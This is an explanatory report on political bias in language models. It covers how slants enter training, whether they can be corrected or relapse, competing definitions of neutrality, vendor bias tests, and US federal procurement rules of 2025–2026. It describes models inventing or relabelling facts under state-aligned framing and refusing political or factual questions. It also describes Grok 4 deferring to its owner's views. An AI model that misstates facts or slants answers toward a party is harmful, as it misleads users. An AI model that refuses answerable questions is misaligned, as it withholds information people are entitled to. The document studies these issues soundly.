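It is also unclear how much of the reframing anyone intended. Switching from English to Chinese raised it from 7.1 to 18.7 per cent in the Chinese models, but also from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent in the other two, which fits a tendency learned from Chinese text. But the Chinese models' excess was concentrated on sensitive pictures, at 18.4 against 5.9 per cent, and was much smaller on politically harmless ones. Deliberate training and learned language probably both contribute, and an outsider who sees only the answer can't separate their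 effects.

### What a model never learned

A model may also leave out a fact because its training text lacked it. Yang and colleagues found that 84.7 per cent of answers either omitted an expected fact or got one wrong. Most of these failures were harmless omissions. In answers with state-aligned framing, 57.0 per cent of failures involved invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9 per cent in the other answers.

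An omission alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the information or has it but doesn't output it. Stopping the model's refusals can help distinguish the two. The edited Qwen recognised what had happened in 1989 without any new training data, so it already had the information. If a model had never been trained on text about an event, stopping its refusals would produce a vague or invented answer, and the only fix would be to supply the missing text through further training or a search tool.

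Gaps in training data can be deliberate or accidental. A government can delete articles before any crawler sees them, and a developer can filter them out, as the TildeOpen team did with Russian text on certain topics. A newspaper that blocks crawlers to protect its business creates a similar gap unintentionally. In each case the text is missing from the training data, so there is no constraint on the model to remove. A developer that kept the discarded pages could add them back fairly easily, while one that never collected them would have to find them first.

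Ko proposes publishing more Traditional Chinese text from Taiwan so that foreign developers will train on it. A Taiwanese law from January 2026 already directs the government to improve the supply of data for AI. More text would change the balance in the training data itself, but it might only raise the scores in Traditional Chinese without changing those in Simplified Chinese.

### Whether learned bias is out of reach

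Deliberate bias can be just as diffuse as accidental bias. To remove the Chinese government's scripted news, which Waight and colleagues traced, a developer would have to find its copies throughout the corpus and pretrain the model again. Conversely, xAI changed Grok 4's apparently accidental habit of looking up its owner's opinions with a few lines in the system prompt. Incidental bias from pretraining is often spread through the weights, but this depends on the stage of training much more than on intention.

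The claim that bias spread through a model's weights cannot be removed is too strong. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that drifted to the political right after fine-tuning on finance posts from Reddit. The posts combined financial advice with a right-leaning way of talking, and the model learned both. Limiting what the model could learn from that combination cut the drift from +0.137 to +0.061 and raised its score for the substance of its financial answers from 0.77 to 0.99. The correction came during fine-tuning, when the developer could still compare the model with its earlier version, so it prevented most of the slant instead of removing it afterward.

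Unlearning is an attempt to remove something a model has learned by training the finished model to stop producing it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that this reduced social stereotypes without reversing them and preserved the models' general abilities. The method trains a model both to forget stereotypes and to retain statements that contradict them. Retaining those statements pushes the model away from the stereotypes, so a better score can't show how much of the original association is gone. Stereotypes are also easier to specify than political slants. A developer can list sentences that call a nationality lazy, but it would be hard to list every sentence that gives one side of a tax debate slightly too much space.

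Some attempts to correct a slant have had little effect. Ko tried to close Bolt's gap between the two Chinese scripts by adjusting the model's internal activity. The gap was 0.39, and it changed by no more than 0.02 at any strength of adjustment that left the model working normally. Another adjustment, aimed at the stance, raised scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06. Reversing it lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11, though the scores had more room to fall than to rise.

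A correction can also reduce measured slant by making the answers less informative. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) tested four ways of reducing slant in two small models that answer from politically framed documents. The slant fell largely because the answers contained fewer facts, a failure the study calls "say less, say neutral". Such answers would not give users a better understanding of what each side had argued.

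### Whether a corrected slant comes back

A finished model rarely stays finished, because companies fine-tune it again for new tasks. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out what such training does to behaviour that a model learned in an earlier round. For a one-word answer, the simplest version of their result can be written as

change in log-odds = step size × (D − a × C₁ + (1 − a) × C₂)

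Here a is the share of answers that show the trained behaviour, and D is how strongly the new training data pulls towards that behaviour. C₁ measures how concentrated the answers showing the behaviour are on a few wordings, and C₂ does the same for all other answers. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so two equally likely wordings give 0.5 and ten give 0.1.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to give balanced answers 90 per cent of the time, using two equally likely stock phrases, while its slanted answers come in five equally likely wordings. If the new data favour neither kind, the bracket is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.43, and the model starts to give balanced answers less often. With ten balanced wordings instead of two, the bracket would be −0.07. A correction that teaches a single stock reply should therefore be more fragile than one with varied examples.

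Huang and colleagues observed the predicted reversals in experiments on safety training and on positive or negative tone. They also found that when they repeated the original training after its effect had faded, the models relearned the behaviour faster than they had learned it the first time. A little slanted data may likewise quickly bring back a political slant that a developer has trained away, but the team didn't test this.

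An older theory by Ji and colleagues predicts that the direction in which a model relapses depends on its pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that the pretraining corpus is so much larger than any fine-tuning set that it keeps pulling the model back towards its original behaviour. If so, a slant from pretraining would tend to return after a developer had offset it, and a slant from fine-tuning would tend to fade. This is the best support for the idea that learned bias is harder to remove than imposed bias, although it separates the two by training stage rather than by intention. The prediction doesn't always hold, since the preference that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining mostly faded in their larger models.

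Tests of whether debiasing survives further training have given mixed results. In *GRADIEND* (2025), which corrected social biases in small models, GPT-2 lost the benefit when it was later fine-tuned on a language task. DistilBERT kept it, and in most of the other models the correction had made little difference to begin with. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) advises developers to repeat debiasing at every later stage of fine-tuning and deployment. None of these studies followed a corrected political slant through further training. The closest case is R1 1776, which relapsed after compression alone.

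### What makes a bias easy to correct

Four properties are better predictors than intention of how hard a bias is to correct: whether its cause can be separated from the rest of the system, whether a version without the bias exists, who has access to the relevant part of the system, and how much the correction would weaken other abilities. The table applies the first three to cases from this section.

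| Bias | Intended? | Separable cause | Version without it | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on DeepSeek's website | Yes | Yes | The same model on another host | The weights |
| Refusals in DeepSeek's 70B model | Very probably | Partly | Llama 3.3 | The weights and some retraining |
| Scripted news in web corpora | By the state | No, copied across many sites | Only after new pretraining | The data and a new pretraining run |
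| Text missing from a corpus | Sometimes | Nothing to remove | Only if someone has the text | The text and further training |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Apparently not | Not fully known | None published | The system prompt, for an offset |
| Rightward drift from finance posts | No | Partly | The model before fine-tuning | Control of the fine-tuning |

A cause of bias is separable if someone can delete it without changing anything else, as with a filter or a line in a prompt. The slant of the partisan models in *PoliTune* was also separable while it was stored in a small set of added weights, because removing those weights restores the original model. Once a developer merges such weights into the model's other weights and discards the original, the slant is no longer separable, even though nobody's intention has changed.

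When a version of the model without the bias exists, a corrector can try to match it and test the result against it. The comparison with Llama shows which refusals DeepSeek's training added. No comparable version exists for Qwen's position on Taiwan, so a corrector has to choose a reference point first. Ko chose the Taiwanese constitution, which would be unacceptable in Beijing.

The same bias can be easy for one person to remove and impossible for another, because they have different access to the system. An operator can offset a bias with a prompt, though often only in part. For example, an instruction to be neutral reduced Qwen 2.5's preference for China but did not eliminate it. Someone with the weights can retrain the model. Only someone with the data can change what the model learned in pretraining, and even then it may be too expensive. More training can sometimes correct a bias without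 access to its cause. With enough preference data, an inherited difference between two of Christian and colleagues' reward models largely disappeared.

The effect of removing bias on a model's other abilities has to be measured each time. The loss was negligible on Perplexity's benchmarks, and the finance model got better at its task. The models that answered from documents lost a large share of the facts.

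Intention still matters indirectly. A developer that imposes a slant usually knows what it changed and may have kept the earlier version, so it starts with two of the four advantages, but it is also the party least likely to use them. Alibaba could probably train a Qwen model to discuss 1989 freely more easily than anyone else could, but Chinese law gives it a strong reason not to. NVIDIA has no such reason to keep Bolt's slant in Simplified Chinese, but it would have to notice the slant first, and it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English.

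## What would count as corrected: balance, public opinion or truth

When xAI deleted the February 2025 line about Musk and Trump, it could return to an earlier prompt. A model that learned a slant from its pretraining data has no usable earlier version, because before pretraining its weights were random and it couldn't write a sentence. Anyone correcting the slant must first decide what the answers should look like instead.

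Restoring an old prompt brings back whatever behavior the weights and the rest of the prompt produced before, which isn't necessarily neutral either. But people who disagree about the right answer on abortion or taxes can still agree on what the old prompt was.

### Five targets and two questions

Developers and critics have proposed at least five targets. They are easiest to compare on one question of fact, "Does human activity cause climate change?", and one of value, "Should Sweden raise the tax on petrol and diesel?" For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 107 proposals, including this tax increase, before the Swedish election of September 2026.

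| Target | Climate change | Fuel tax |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half the answer for each view | Half the answer for each side |
| Middle of public or party opinion | Whatever the typical voter believes | A position between those of the parties |
| Expert consensus or truth | Yes, with the evidence | The likely effects of a rise, but no verdict |
| Declining to take a side | No answer | No answer, or facts without a recommendation |
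| Adapting to the user | A different answer for believers and sceptics | Arguments that fit the user's priorities |

Giving both sides equal space works for the fuel tax, since each side has arguments its opponents would take seriously. On climate change, it would give a fringe view the same weight as the evidence, a fault known as both-sidesism. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) describe a narrower version called reasonable pluralism, in which a model presents only the reasonable views. They took the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so someone still has to decide which views qualify.

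When Fisher and colleagues tested models on statements from the UN's declaration of human rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers. They counted these answers as mistakes because they had judged that universal rights need no balancing. Many readers would agree, but a government that rejects some of those rights would see that judgement as a political choice.

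The middle of public or party opinion is easier to measure than reasonableness, but it is a poor guide to facts, since a majority can be wrong about the climate. On values, it depends on which public the developer surveys and when. If the parties move to the right after an election, a model can become biased by this standard even though its answers stay the same. A survey does at least tie the target to something other than the developer's own taste, which is useful for questions that no measurement can settle, such as how high a fuel tax should be. But a model that recommends a small tax rise because it lies halfway between the parties' positions is still taking a position on the tax.

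Expert consensus gives the only satisfactory answer on climate change, but it can't settle whether the tax is justified. Economists can estimate how much less people would drive and which households would pay most, but those estimates can't determine how much hardship in the countryside is worth accepting for a given cut in emissions. Sceptics object that experts have political views too. That is a good reason to examine the experts' evidence, since evidence, unlike an opinion poll, can show that a consensus is wrong.

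Accuracy can also conflict with equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. If one party's supporters repeat more false claims, an accurate model will correct them more often and will appear biased on a test that counts corrections. Training on facts doesn't guarantee political balance either, since most of the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained to prefer true statements still leaned left.

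A model can also decline to take a side. In Brookings's quiz-based test, Google's Gemini refused to answer even after repeated requests, stating that as an AI it had no political beliefs. Refusing to say who should win an election does little harm, but refusing the climate question withholds a known fact, and refusing the tax question leaves the user without either side's arguments. Refusing also tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and it is itself a bias if the model declines one party's requests more often than the other's.

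In a milder version, the model gives the facts but no recommendation. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate the Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined. Arya, a chatbot that the conservative social network Gab built to lean right, gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. Even a bare fact can bias an answer, though. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may think the model approves of that figure.

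A model can instead adapt to each user's views, which Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality and compare to a therapist repeating a patient's thought. Each user gets the slant they would have chosen, so the developer doesn't impose one slant on everybody. A voter who cares most about household costs may reasonably want an answer on fuel tax to begin with those costs. However, such a model may confirm what people already believe and keep opposing arguments from them, and on climate change it would tell different people different facts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* limits this kind of adaptation. Users can change the tone and delivery of ChatGPT's answers, but according to the company these settings "don't change the facts".

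None of the five works well on both questions. A developer could follow expert consensus on factual questions and give competing views equal space on value questions, but would then have to sort every question into one kind or the other, and many are mixed. For example, "Does immigration harm the economy?" has a factual part about wages and a value part about whose wages matter most.

### Whether neutrality is possible

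Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political view. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. The training data and the people who rate answers also have slants. And because a model picks its words partly at random, even one that was neutral on average would sometimes produce a slanted answer.

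Rawls distinguished three senses of neutrality. A neutral procedure doesn't depend on anyone's view of the good life, a neutral aim isn't meant to favour any such view, and a neutral effect leaves no view with more or fewer followers. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he held that the three can't all hold at once and that neutrality of effect is impossible, since institutions such as schools always shape which beliefs flourish. In these terms, deliberate bias is a failure of aim. A developer whose model has an incidental slant may have had a neutral aim and still not achieved a neutral effect.

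The usual reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues build on this with eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting several views or labelling an answer as slanted. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating all users alike or publishing a "nutrition label" of its leanings. The last applies to the whole market, where people could choose among models with different slants. Two of the eight conflict, because a model can't both give everyone the same answer and adapt to each user.

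They also tested how models handled questions of political opinion. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3 per cent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8 per cent and Llama 3.3 in 8.1 per cent. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and when two people checked a small sample, agreement was 75 per cent. The models are now old, but the spread suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model takes sides.

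The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing against anyone who promises a perfectly neutral chatbot, but it doesn't excuse any particular slant. Odds of 18 to 1 in favour of China in disputed incidents are further from even than odds of 2 to 1, and we can see that without a theory of perfect neutrality. Raz's reply also has a weakness, because "nearer to neutral" requires a target too, and a model can move nearer to one target while moving away from another.

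### The Swedish election under different targets

In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues combined 107 proposals, most of them from voter-guide websites that match people to parties, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. They worded each task three ways (neutrally, in favour of the proposal and against it) and sent every version to six models in Swedish in July and August 2026, which produced just over 148,000 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a scale from "only pro" to "only con", and the team converted the labels into scores from +2 (full support) through 0 (balance) to −2 (full opposition). Human coders had not finished checking Gemini's labels when the study appeared.

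For a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 scored −0.46 on the neutrally worded tasks, while the other five models averaged +0.83. By comparison with other models, Grok is the outlier. But of the eight parties in parliament, three fully supported the proposal, one mildly opposed it and four fully opposed it. Their average position is therefore

(3 × 2 − 1 − 4 × 2) ÷ 8 = −0.375

and Grok is much closer to it than the other models are. If the target is instead a balanced text each time, Grok fails, since only 25 of its 77 texts were neutral and the rest included both supportive and opposing ones. The same 77 texts are extreme, close to the middle or unbalanced, depending on the target.

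For the election as a whole, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that no party had benefited and that only Grok stood out. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant after the team adjusted for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party.

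How much this says about the models' politics depends on the distance measure. For each of the 97 proposals on which every party had a position, the team took the gap between the model's score and the party's, and then averaged the gaps. The designers of the voter guides gave every party a score of +2, +1, −1 or −2 on each proposal, with no neutral option. Suppose a model wrote balanced texts about everything and so scored 0 throughout. Its distance to a party would be

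distance = 1 + share of proposals on which the party holds a strong position

or 1.5 for a party with strong positions on half the proposals. The measured distances to the Social Democrats were 1.45 to 1.52. They may be the nearest party only because they hold fewer strong positions, not because the texts agree with them.

A model that tends to support whatever the prompt mentions can also score near the centre without being moderate on any issue, because its support for left-wing proposals offsets its support for right-wing ones. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the existing Gender Recognition Act, although one proposal extends a reform and the other undoes one. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 neutrally worded proposals. The wording may have encouraged this, since the study's example of a neutral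 task is an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

This can't explain Grok's results. Grok took the conservative side both times, opposing a third legal gender and supporting the repeal (+1.92). It was also more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public (+1.36 versus +0.54), imprisoning children (+1.40 versus +0.63) and requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22 versus −0.03). Grok's difference from the other models on gender, crime and migration is therefore better established than the centrism of the other five. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this difference to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

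### Other countries and other reference points

Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier American study with a similar design, which found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the results differ because Sweden is further to the left on matters such as tax and welfare. If so, a model's essay on public healthcare could count as left-wing in the United States and centrist in Sweden. The two studies don't prove this, since they also differ in language and in the proposals they used.

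Which model looks more balanced can depend on the test. In June 2026, a test by *The Washington Post* found mostly left-leaning arguments from the model behind ChatGPT and two-sided answers from Gemini. In a test in Sweden two months later, OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six. Its texts were mostly neutral on 77 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini. A newer version, another language or a different definition of left-leaning could each explain the reversal. A claim that "ChatGPT leans left" is therefore incomplete without the version, the country and the reference point.

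Most studies, including the Swedish one, leave out what a chatbot remembers about its user. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT included it, in five states with competitive Senate races. The audit used the answer that the same person got with memory switched off as its reference point, rather than the views of a party or the public. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that two answers differed more in slant when only one of them used memory than when neither did. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a scale from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), which would be hard to notice in any one conversation.

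Individual answers could move much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended voting for the Democrat. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Both answers moved towards the user's own party, which made the Ohio answer more balanced and the Michigan answer less so. Someone whose target is equal space would call the Ohio change a correction and the Michigan change a bias. Someone who thinks a chatbot should treat all users alike would object to both.

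The shift that the audit measured seemed to come from emphasis, which falls between OpenAI's categories of tone and facts. A promise to leave the facts alone would therefore not rule out such shifts. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because the settings it describes are not the same feature as memory.

### What the laboratories test for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias, with different targets.

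| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing views | Objectivity by default, with the user in control |
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| What the grader compares | Two answers to opposing requests | One answer with a set of rules |
| Main grader | A Claude model | GPT-5 thinking |
| Result | 98.3% even-handed (Mythos 5.1, September 2026) | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models (October 2025) |

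Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains the paired method. One prompt might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and its partner might ask it to argue for the Republicans'. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair gets a low score. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The conditions differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without them.

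Later Claude models scored much the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 per cent for two of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 per cent for the older Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The score rose because Mythos 5.1 treated opposing political sides more equally when asked for persuasion or for humorous stories with a political point.

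A high score means that a model serves both sides equally well when asked. Individual answers can still be unbalanced, and in the 2025 test Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 per cent of its answers. The score also doesn't measure what a model writes when nobody has asked for a side. Grok did well on Anthropic's test, and in the Swedish study it argued for or against proposals on request more than 90 per cent of the time, but it still leaned to the right on gender and migration when the wording was neutral.

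The test can also conflict with the goal of truth. The grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence, and some prompts ask what research supports a given position. Where the research mostly supports one side, an accurate model will give unequal answers and lose points. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude also require factual accuracy, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure it.

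OpenAI asks about each topic in five ways, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. On its scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, o3, the worst of the earlier models, scored 0.138. The models did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones, and angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did. One rule forbids covering only one side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". The word "legitimate" limits which views count, as "reasonable" does in Fisher's version of equal space, and OpenAI decides which views are legitimate.

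OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show any political bias. Most of those answers are about recipes, homework or code, so the figure is weak evidence about bias in answers on politics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lists political neutrality among the company's aims. However, the safety section of its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers topics such as disallowed content and mental health and has no score for political bias.

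Both companies use their own models to grade their own models. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test, whereas Brookings complained that OpenAI had given no way to reproduce its results. Rerunning a test doesn't settle whether its standard is right, though. When Anthropic compared graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of the samples, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. The models may be more careful than people, or they may apply the same narrower standard of fairness. If people disagree on about 15 per cent of samples, a rise in a model's score from 95 to 98 per cent shows that it fits the grader's standard better, but many users could still find its answers slanted.

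## Rules that forbid only intentional bias

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own definitions of political bias, but a company that sells a language model to the US government has to meet the government's definition. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July. It directs agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", one on truth and one on neutrality. The neutrality principle includes a ban that depends on what the developer intended. The order applies only to federal purchasing.

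### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A false answer violates this principle even if nobody intended it.

The ideological neutrality principle has two sentences. The first requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas ..." (diversity, equity and inclusion). The second forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". A model may therefore write a campaign speech for a user who asks for one, and a developer may build in a point of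 view that users can easily see.

The order doesn't define "intentionally", so it is unclear whether a slant that the developer foresaw and accepted would count as intentional. It is also unclear whether the sentence about neutral tools creates a separate duty. The word "manipulate" suggests a person steering the answers, but an agency could still insist on neutral answers whatever caused a slant.

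One of the order's examples is an unnamed major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, which matches the complaints about Google's Gemini. The order attributes the changes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, but Google described the historical errors as an unintended result of tuning for variety. If Google is right, the errors conflict with the order's requirement of historical accuracy but not with its ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments. The order may not apply to image generators, because it defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses.

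### What vendors have to disclose

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Its director set them out in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". For every purchase of a language model, agencies must request:

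- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test results
- tutorials, guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Depending on how they plan to use the model, agencies may also request:

- system prompts, particularly instructions for cases where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
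- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy, and any training that took place outside the United States
- results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts
- details of content filters, and of changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- changes by a reseller, including fine-tuning and added system prompts.

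An agency that requests only the minimum may therefore never see the system prompt, where an intended slant is easiest to find. It may also buy from a reseller that knows little about how the developer trained the model. Vought tells agencies to take this into account and to avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Under the order, a vendor that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for taking the model out of service.

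### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The Department of Energy went further than the order in a clause for new AI contracts, which it sent to its contracting officers in a letter on 8 May 2026. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality by results. Unless a user requests otherwise, a system's answers must not consistently help or harm "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contract clause uses the word "intentionally" only once, in a passage on partisan framing in answers to general informational questions.

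Contractors must also test for ideological bias, using government-approved question sets, and repeat the tests every year. If the department finds a systematic slant, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. The department can obtain, on request, system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. The letter doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, which include the contracts to run most of the department's national laboratories.

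This wording covers incidental slants, but read literally, its ban on favouring any "viewpoint" would also stop a model from favouring the view that human activity causes climate change over the view that it doesn't. The clause's truth-seeking part requires that preference, and the clause doesn't specify which part takes priority.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, changed its approach twice. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It kept the ban on intentional encoding but omitted the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles.

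The June draft removed that qualifier, so contractors simply had to ensure compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also listed ways of embedding political judgments, including "training data selection, fine-tuning", reference documents and system prompts (quoted in Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). The draft thus covered every stage at which a slant can enter, but only if the contractor introduced it on purpose. It also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before they became liable for the cost of removing a model (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

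Civil liberties groups and companies both objected. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups argued that the principles were undefined and technically infeasible. They also warned that the government could use its own benchmarks to press developers into serving an administration's political aims. Contractors worried about being held responsible for other companies' models. One industry coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

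GSA issued its clause at the end of September. It dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to the principles, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

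| Text | What it requires on political slant | Role of intention |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Neutral tools; no intentionally encoded judgments unless users prompt or can see them | Decisive for the explicit ban |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Commercial efforts towards the same, without the user exception | Decisive for the explicit ban |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favouring in default behaviour; testing and repair | Almost none |
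| GSA's second draft, June 2026 | Neutral tools; no intentional embedding at any stage | Decisive for the explicit ban |
| GSA's issued clause, September 2026 | Reasonable efforts at objectivity; government tests for ideological content | None |

The executive order still binds the agencies that buy through GSA, and contractors may still have to provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that officials could label any content they disliked "ideological".

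### Four slants under the order

Suppose the chatbot on a federal housing agency's website calls rent caps fair three times as often as it calls them harmful. Under the executive order, the agency's grounds for complaint depend on how the bias arose.

If the vendor used a system prompt to instruct the model to defend rent caps, the ban on intentional encoding applies. The vendor chose the slant, and a tenant who uses the website cannot see the instruction.

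If the website displays the same prompt beside the chat window, the exception to the ban applies. It is less clear whether it applies if the vendor shows the prompt only to the agency. The exception is for judgments that the *end user* can readily see, and the end user here is the tenant. But the order also directed OMB to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, and it doesn't specify to whom. Under the Energy Department's clause, even an openly displayed prompt could be a violation, because that clause exempts only a perspective that the user explicitly requests.

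The slant could instead come from preference raters. If the vendor hired them for their price and availability, and they happened to like arguments for rent caps, the vendor trained the slant into the model without meaning to. The ban doesn't apply then, on the ordinary reading of "intentionally". It would apply if the vendor had picked the raters for their politics or told them which side to favour. The case is harder if the vendor discovered the slant and kept it because it liked the result. That would be purposeful under the Supreme Court's test in *Feeney*, but the order doesn't adopt a specific test.

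The ban applies even less to a slant that comes from web text, since nobody at the vendor chose it. It also wouldn't apply to text planted by a foreign government, because the order restricts only developers. But a vendor would violate the ban if it removed every article critical of rent caps from its training data to shift the model's answers.

If the sentence about neutral tools adds no separate duty, only the truth-seeking principle could apply to the accidental slants from raters and web text. It would apply if the chatbot stated as settled fact that rent caps never reduce the supply of housing, but would hardly apply if it said that rent caps are fair, which is a value judgment. An answer that contains only accurate statements, nearly all of them favourable to rent caps, is a less clear case. The agency could argue that it lacks "objectivity", and the vendor could reply that every sentence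 is accurate.

The truth-seeking principle also applies to slants from both kinds of prompt. Displaying an instruction to mislead people about housing supply doesn't make the resulting answers true.

### Proving intention

A common objection to these rules is that intention is hard to prove by examining a model. Experiments can show when a slant appeared in training but not why, and a vendor can describe almost any slant as a side effect of training for helpfulness.

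Agencies can request prompts, training information and test results instead of inferring intention from a model's answers, and they can make disclosure a condition of payment. Investigators can also consider circumstances, such as Musk's public complaint about Grok. Disclosure works best for system prompts, which are readable instructions. It works less well for fine-tuning, because M-26-04 doesn't specifically mention instructions to raters, and a reseller may have no access to them. A ban on intentional bias is therefore easiest to enforce for system prompts, which are also where slants are easiest to remove.

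### The advantage of not looking

If knowledge is part of what makes a slant intentional, a rule that forbids only intentional bias gives developers a reason not to test for bias. If a developer finds a slant and sells the model unchanged, an agency could cite the test results as evidence that the developer accepted it, while a developer that never tests can truthfully say it knew of no slant.

Disclosure only partly solves this, because the memorandum lets agencies request the results of bias evaluations "conducted by the vendor", and the vendor may not have conducted any. GSA's first draft had a similar gap. It required contractors to report a change that materially increased bias within seven days of identifying the change.

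Making tests compulsory removes most of the advantage, and the Energy Department has done so. GSA's approach is for the government to run tests itself. Both approaches require someone to decide what a neutral answer is, which the ban on intentional encoding largely made unnecessary for accidental slants. The June draft would have let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against a contractor over bias. Contractors can prepare for a secret test only by guessing what officials regard as ideological. Publishing the benchmarks would make it easier for developers to train for the test, but it would also let outsiders check whether the test was partisan.

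### When correction is itself intentional

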